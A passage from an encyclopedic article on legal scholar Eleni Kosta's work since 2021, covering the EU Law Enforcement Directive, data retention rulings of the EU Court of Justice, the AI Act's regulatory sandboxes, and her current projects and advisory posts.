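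This supports Kosta's point that automated surveillance may leave a person with no evidence to show a court. The judges dealt with the problem by drawing an inference in the applicant's favour, as the existing rules allowed. The same approach could help other applicants if they have noticed something that needs explaining.

Glukhin knew about the surveillance because the police arrested him. Nobody disputed that he was a victim, and the technology had matched one face to one name, so his case did not involve a group whose members remain unknown. The European Court of Human Rights also expressly limited itself to whether the processing of his data was justified. It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live facial recognition, but as Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia*, it did not treat the technology as inherently incompatible with fundamental rights.

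By September 2020 Moscow had about 175,000 cameras with live facial recognition. According to a United Nations report quoted in the judgment, when the authorities use the technology at a demonstration, they process the face of everyone the cameras capture. The court did not decide whether a passenger who walked past the same cameras but was never stopped by the police could claim to be a victim.

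## Books, projects and advisory work since 2021

Much of Kosta's recent work is about EU rules such as the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities. Police in an EU country would have had to comply with this directive if they had used facial recognition to search for Nikolay Glukhin. Between 2022 and 2025, Kosta co-edited four books, on data protection in general, police data, data retention and artificial intelligence.

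### The Law Enforcement Directive

The EU adopted the directive in 2016 together with the GDPR, and Kosta calls it the "little brother of the GDPR" in an interview, Oxford University Press' *Data protection, the LED, and the evolving landscape of AI governance* (2024). It replaced a decision of 2008 that covered only data that police forces sent across borders. The new directive also covers what a force does with data inside its own country. Its main rules differ from the GDPR's because a suspect can hardly be asked to cooperate:

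- The police do not need consent. They may process data if this is necessary for a task that the law gives them.
- They must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses.
- They may use biometric data to identify someone, as in facial recognition, only where strictly necessary.
- They may not take a decision that seriously affects someone by automated means alone, unless a law allows it and the person can at least have a human look at the case.
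- People can ask what the police hold on them, but the police may refuse in order to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf.

Under the last rule, as in the French procedure for surveillance complaints, the authority may tell the person only that it has carried out the check. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the person can challenge this answer in court.

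The directive does not apply to national security, so it would not help the nurse in the earlier example, whose records an intelligence service had searched. It would apply if the police ran the same system to find suspects.

Kosta and Franziska Boehm, a law professor in Karlsruhe, edited *The EU Law Enforcement Directive LED* (2024), a 992-page commentary on Directive 2016/680. It was the first detailed commentary on the directive, according to *First commentary on the EU Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) (LED)* (2024), an announcement by FIZ Karlsruhe, the research institute where Boehm works. Specialists explain the directive article by article, and introductory chapters cover its history, the Council of Europe and Brexit. Kosta's own contributions include the entry on Article 65, a single sentence addressing the directive to the member states.

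When the publisher asked which areas needed more research, Kosta answered "case law". The member states had taken years to write the directive into national law, so disputes about it were only beginning to reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in any number. Boehm agreed and added automated decisions and police use of AI, which she wanted more critical voices to help limit.

On 30 January 2024, for example, the day after the commentary came out, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Bulgaria could not keep convicted people's fingerprints and DNA until their death without regularly reviewing whether it still needed the data. That October it ruled on an Austrian case in which the police had found cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man and tried to unlock his phone without a judge's approval and without telling him. The court held that the directive covers even a failed attempt to access the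 data on a phone, and that the police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

### A divided framework

The EU could have put the police under the GDPR. Until 2009, its treaties kept police cooperation separate from the single market, and the Data Protection Directive did not cover it. The Lisbon Treaty removed most of this separation and gave the EU one legal basis for data protection in both fields. But in 2012 the European Commission proposed two laws, a regulation for most of society and a directive for the police. In 2018 the EU adopted a third law for its own institutions.

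Kosta examines this decision critically in *A divided European data protection framework*, a chapter in the *Research Handbook on EU Data Protection Law* (2022). She edited the 23-chapter volume with Ronald Leenes. The assistant editor was Irene Kamara, one of the doctoral students Kosta had thanked in her inaugural address.

In a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, the governments had said that police and judicial cooperation might need specific data protection rules because of its nature. A directive also lets each state fit the rules into its own criminal procedure. But a single law can contain exceptions for the police, so the need for special rules does not by itself justify a separate law.

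The main difficulty with having both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive is that data move between them. A phone company holds a customer's location data under the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. Once the police obtain a copy, the Law Enforcement Directive governs that copy, and the customer's rights change although the data are the same. If the police later use the copy for something other than police work, such as a disciplinary case against an officer, the GDPR generally applies again.

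Other scholars have raised related objections. Soon after the Commission published its proposals, Cannataci warned in *Defying the logic, forgetting the facts* (2013) that the law on surveillance might become more complex or uncertain. Robinson, in *Effective Data Protection and Direct Cooperation on Digital Evidence*, asks whether the neat separation matches what happens when companies hand data to investigators. In the same handbook as Kosta's chapter, Magdalena Brewczyńska examines the boundary between the two laws.

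### Ten years of data retention rulings

Data retention laws require telecom providers to keep traffic data, such as call records, and location data so that the authorities can ask for them later. The EU made retention compulsory in 2006, for periods of between six months and two years.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice annulled the 2006 directive. The directive had covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no proper conditions for police access. But the national laws implementing it did not lapse with it. In their *Introduction* (2025) to a book on the subject, Kosta and Kamara describe how disputes over these laws in the member states led to the later rulings.

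The day after the judgment, the Swedish provider Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data, and the regulator ordered it to continue. In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), which joined the resulting case with a British one, the court ruled that EU law does not allow a state to make providers keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. States could order targeted retention, for instance for a group of people or an area with a link to serious crime.

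Several governments refused to accept this. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court kept the ban for ordinary police work but permitted more for other purposes. In a second case of the same name (2024), it ruled on a French agency that pursued people for sharing films and music illegally and needed to find the names behind their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans*, describe the result as a hierarchy, in which a more serious purpose justifies a more serious interference. Both work for digital rights groups and criticise the later rulings.

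| Purpose | What a state may make providers keep |
|---|---|
| National security | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited time, while there is a genuine and serious threat |
| Serious crime | Targeted traffic and location data; everyone's source IP addresses for a limited time |
| Crime in general | The civil identity of users; since 2024 also source IP addresses, if strictly separated from other data |

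### From keeping the data to using them

*Data retention in Europe and beyond* (Kosta and Kamara, 2025) brings together scholars, judges and practitioners to assess these rulings. Eleven of its 27 chapters each cover one member state, and others cover India, Japan and the United States. The editors asked for final texts by February 2024, two months before the second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, and discussed what followed the ruling in Ireland and Belgium in their introduction. Another chapter covers data retention in a proposed ePrivacy Regulation. In February 2025, a month before the book came out, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

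Kosta's own chapter, subtitled "Towards the Regulation of Access", follows the case law of the EU Court of Justice. In 2014 the court annulled the directive for several reasons, including its lack of rules on access. In 2016 it required a judge or an independent body to approve access beforehand, except in urgent cases. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about thefts, it held that a public prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to give this approval. By 2024 the conditions for access depended largely on how providers stored the data and what the authority could learn by combining them. The French agency could normally match an IP address to a name without a judge's approval, but needed an independent check once repeated matches might reveal details of someone's private life.

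Strict access rules are attractive because they let the police investigate crimes that nobody foresaw. Targeted retention cannot do this well, since a provider has to know in advance whose data to keep. But access rules do not protect people against a thief who breaks into the database, or a later government that changes the rules. Berthélémy and Lund point out that the court has always treated keeping the data as an interference, whether or not anyone looks at them.

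The 2020 ruling also bears on Kosta's argument about algorithmic surveillance and people who never learn of it. In considering France's anti-terrorist "black boxes", the court allowed automated analysis of everyone's data only during a serious threat to national security, and required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities act on it. The authorities must also publish general information about the analysis and individually notify anyone they identify for a closer look, as soon as doing so no longer endangers their work.

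Under this rule, a service that puts the nurse's number in a group of 400 does not have to write to her, but one that finds out her name to examine her records eventually must. People who stay in the group remain unaware, so the rule addresses only part of Kosta's concern. Two chapters of the book, by Niovi Vavoula and Maria Grazia Porcedda, deal with automated analysis.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

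The EU has had no general data retention law since 2014. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it would assess the case for a new one, and in November 2026 Berthélémy and Lund still referred to its "plans". For now each state has its own law, within the court's limits.

Those limits may change. Two Belgian data retention laws were struck down after the rulings of 2014 and 2020, and Belgium adopted a third in 2022. Vanessa Franssen and Catherine Van de Heyning's chapter on it in Kosta and Kamara's book is titled "Third Time Lucky, or Three Strikes and You're Out?" The Belgian Constitutional Court has upheld most of the law, including retention in selected areas, which Berthélémy and Lund say cover almost the entire country. It asked the EU Court of Justice about the parts that let providers keep data to deal with fraud and network security breaches.

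On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU Court of Justice, proposed an answer. According to the Court of Justice's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he considers several of the Belgian rules unlawful, partly because providers may choose which data to keep and extend the retention period. But he would apply the reasoning of the 2024 ruling much more widely. A state could then order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight crime, if providers kept the categories so strictly apart that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life.

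Szpunar argues on practical grounds that the present hierarchy makes providers maintain several overlapping sets of data, one for each purpose, which increases the risk of a breach. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the court created this complexity by weakening its original ban, and should not solve it by weakening the ban further. Another difficulty with his proposal is that keeping a phone's locations apart from its call records would not hide where its owner sleeps. Location data can reveal a great deal by itself, as the FIDIS tracking study showed using only GPS positions.

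The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

### Artificial intelligence

Kosta edited her fourth book, *Data protection, privacy and artificial intelligence* (2025), with Dara Hallinan, Paul De Hert and Suzanne Nusselder. It is part of the book series of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels. The subtitle, *To govern or to be governed, that is the question*, refers to the subject of the 2024 conference, whether anyone can govern AI.

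The Council of the EU approved the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, during that conference week. Kosta, who sat on the conference's scientific committee, told Oxford University Press that data protection and AI do not overlap but are "certainly closely related". The subjects are distinct, but the two sets of rules often apply to the same act. For example, the AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and this rule takes precedence over the Law Enforcement Directive's rule on biometric data. The AI Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Like the directive, it does not cover national security.

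Tilburg University lists Kosta as a member of the AI Board's subgroup on regulatory sandboxes, but does not say whether she represents a government or another body, or serves in a personal capacity. The Board coordinates how the member states apply the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Board*, each state has a representative on the Board and the Commission's AI Office runs its secretariat.

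A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under the supervision of a public authority, before putting it on the market. Participation is voluntary. The company learns what the law requires of its product, and the authority learns how the product works. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also mentions special measures for start-ups and other small firms. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine, but remains liable for any damage it causes.

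Sandboxes are relevant to Kosta's field because the AI Act lets companies use personal data in them that was collected for another purpose. Companies may do this only for certain public interests, such as health or public safety, and only if anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it at the end.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. States can set one up jointly or join an existing one, according to the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*. To prevent 27 different systems, the Commission has to set common rules in an implementing regulation, which the states can discuss in the subgroup. The subgroup first met on 5 December 2024, when the AI Office presented a discussion paper and asked for feedback, according to the slides *Spanish Pilot presentation*.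 The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor published comments on them.

### Current projects

Tilburg University records Kosta as an investigator in four projects that were running in December 2026.

| Project | Dates | Kosta's role |
|---|---|---|
| INTERSCT, on the security of internet-connected devices | May 2021 to May 2029 | One of three principal investigators |
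| ALGOSOC, on public values in a society that relies on algorithms | October 2022 to October 2032 | One of seven co-principal investigators |
| LEA-DATA, on police access to repurposed data | June 2024 to August 2027 | Principal investigator |
| CONSENTIS, on managing identity and consent online | November 2024 to October 2027 | Principal investigator |

Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam leads ALGOSOC. TILT places the project in its research on AI governance and human rights, which includes the right to an effective remedy.

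LEA-DATA is closest in subject to the books on police data and data retention. It deals with repurposed data, which someone collected for one reason and the police use for another, such as locations recorded by a restaurant app. The project aims to set out checks and balances to protect people's fundamental rights when the police ask for such data. Kosta works on it with Bryce Newell, who wrote the chapter on the United States in the data retention book.

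Through the CONSENTIS project, Kosta has returned to the subject of her doctorate and to the kind of consortium in which she began. At a 2025 cyber security conference, she and 14 co-authors presented the project's framework for managing identity and consent. She and Gabriela Figueiredo Peluso Lopes, the project's researcher at Tilburg, also edited its data management plan, which sets out how the partners handle their research data.

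### Editorial and advisory posts

In April 2024 timelex listed Kosta as an associate editor of the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology* and a member of the editorial board of the *European Data Protection Law Review*. It also listed her on the board of the Information Technology and Law Series. Bieker's *The Right to Data Protection* (2022), a book in that series, lists her as a series editor.

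The same list includes two networks run by Europol, the EU's police agency. One connects data protection experts. The other, in which Kosta was an observer, brings banks together with the police and the authorities that investigate money laundering. timelex gives no dates for any of these positions, so they may have changed.

Tilburg University dates most of her other outside posts:

| Post | Period |
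|---|---|
| Member of the Cyprus council that recognises higher education qualifications (KYSATS) | Since August 2021 |
| Board member of the CUIC Foundation | July to October 2022 |
| Adviser to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities | November 2022 to June 2023 |
| Individual expert for Expertise France, the French agency for international technical cooperation | May 2025 to November 2026 |

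She remains an associate of timelex.
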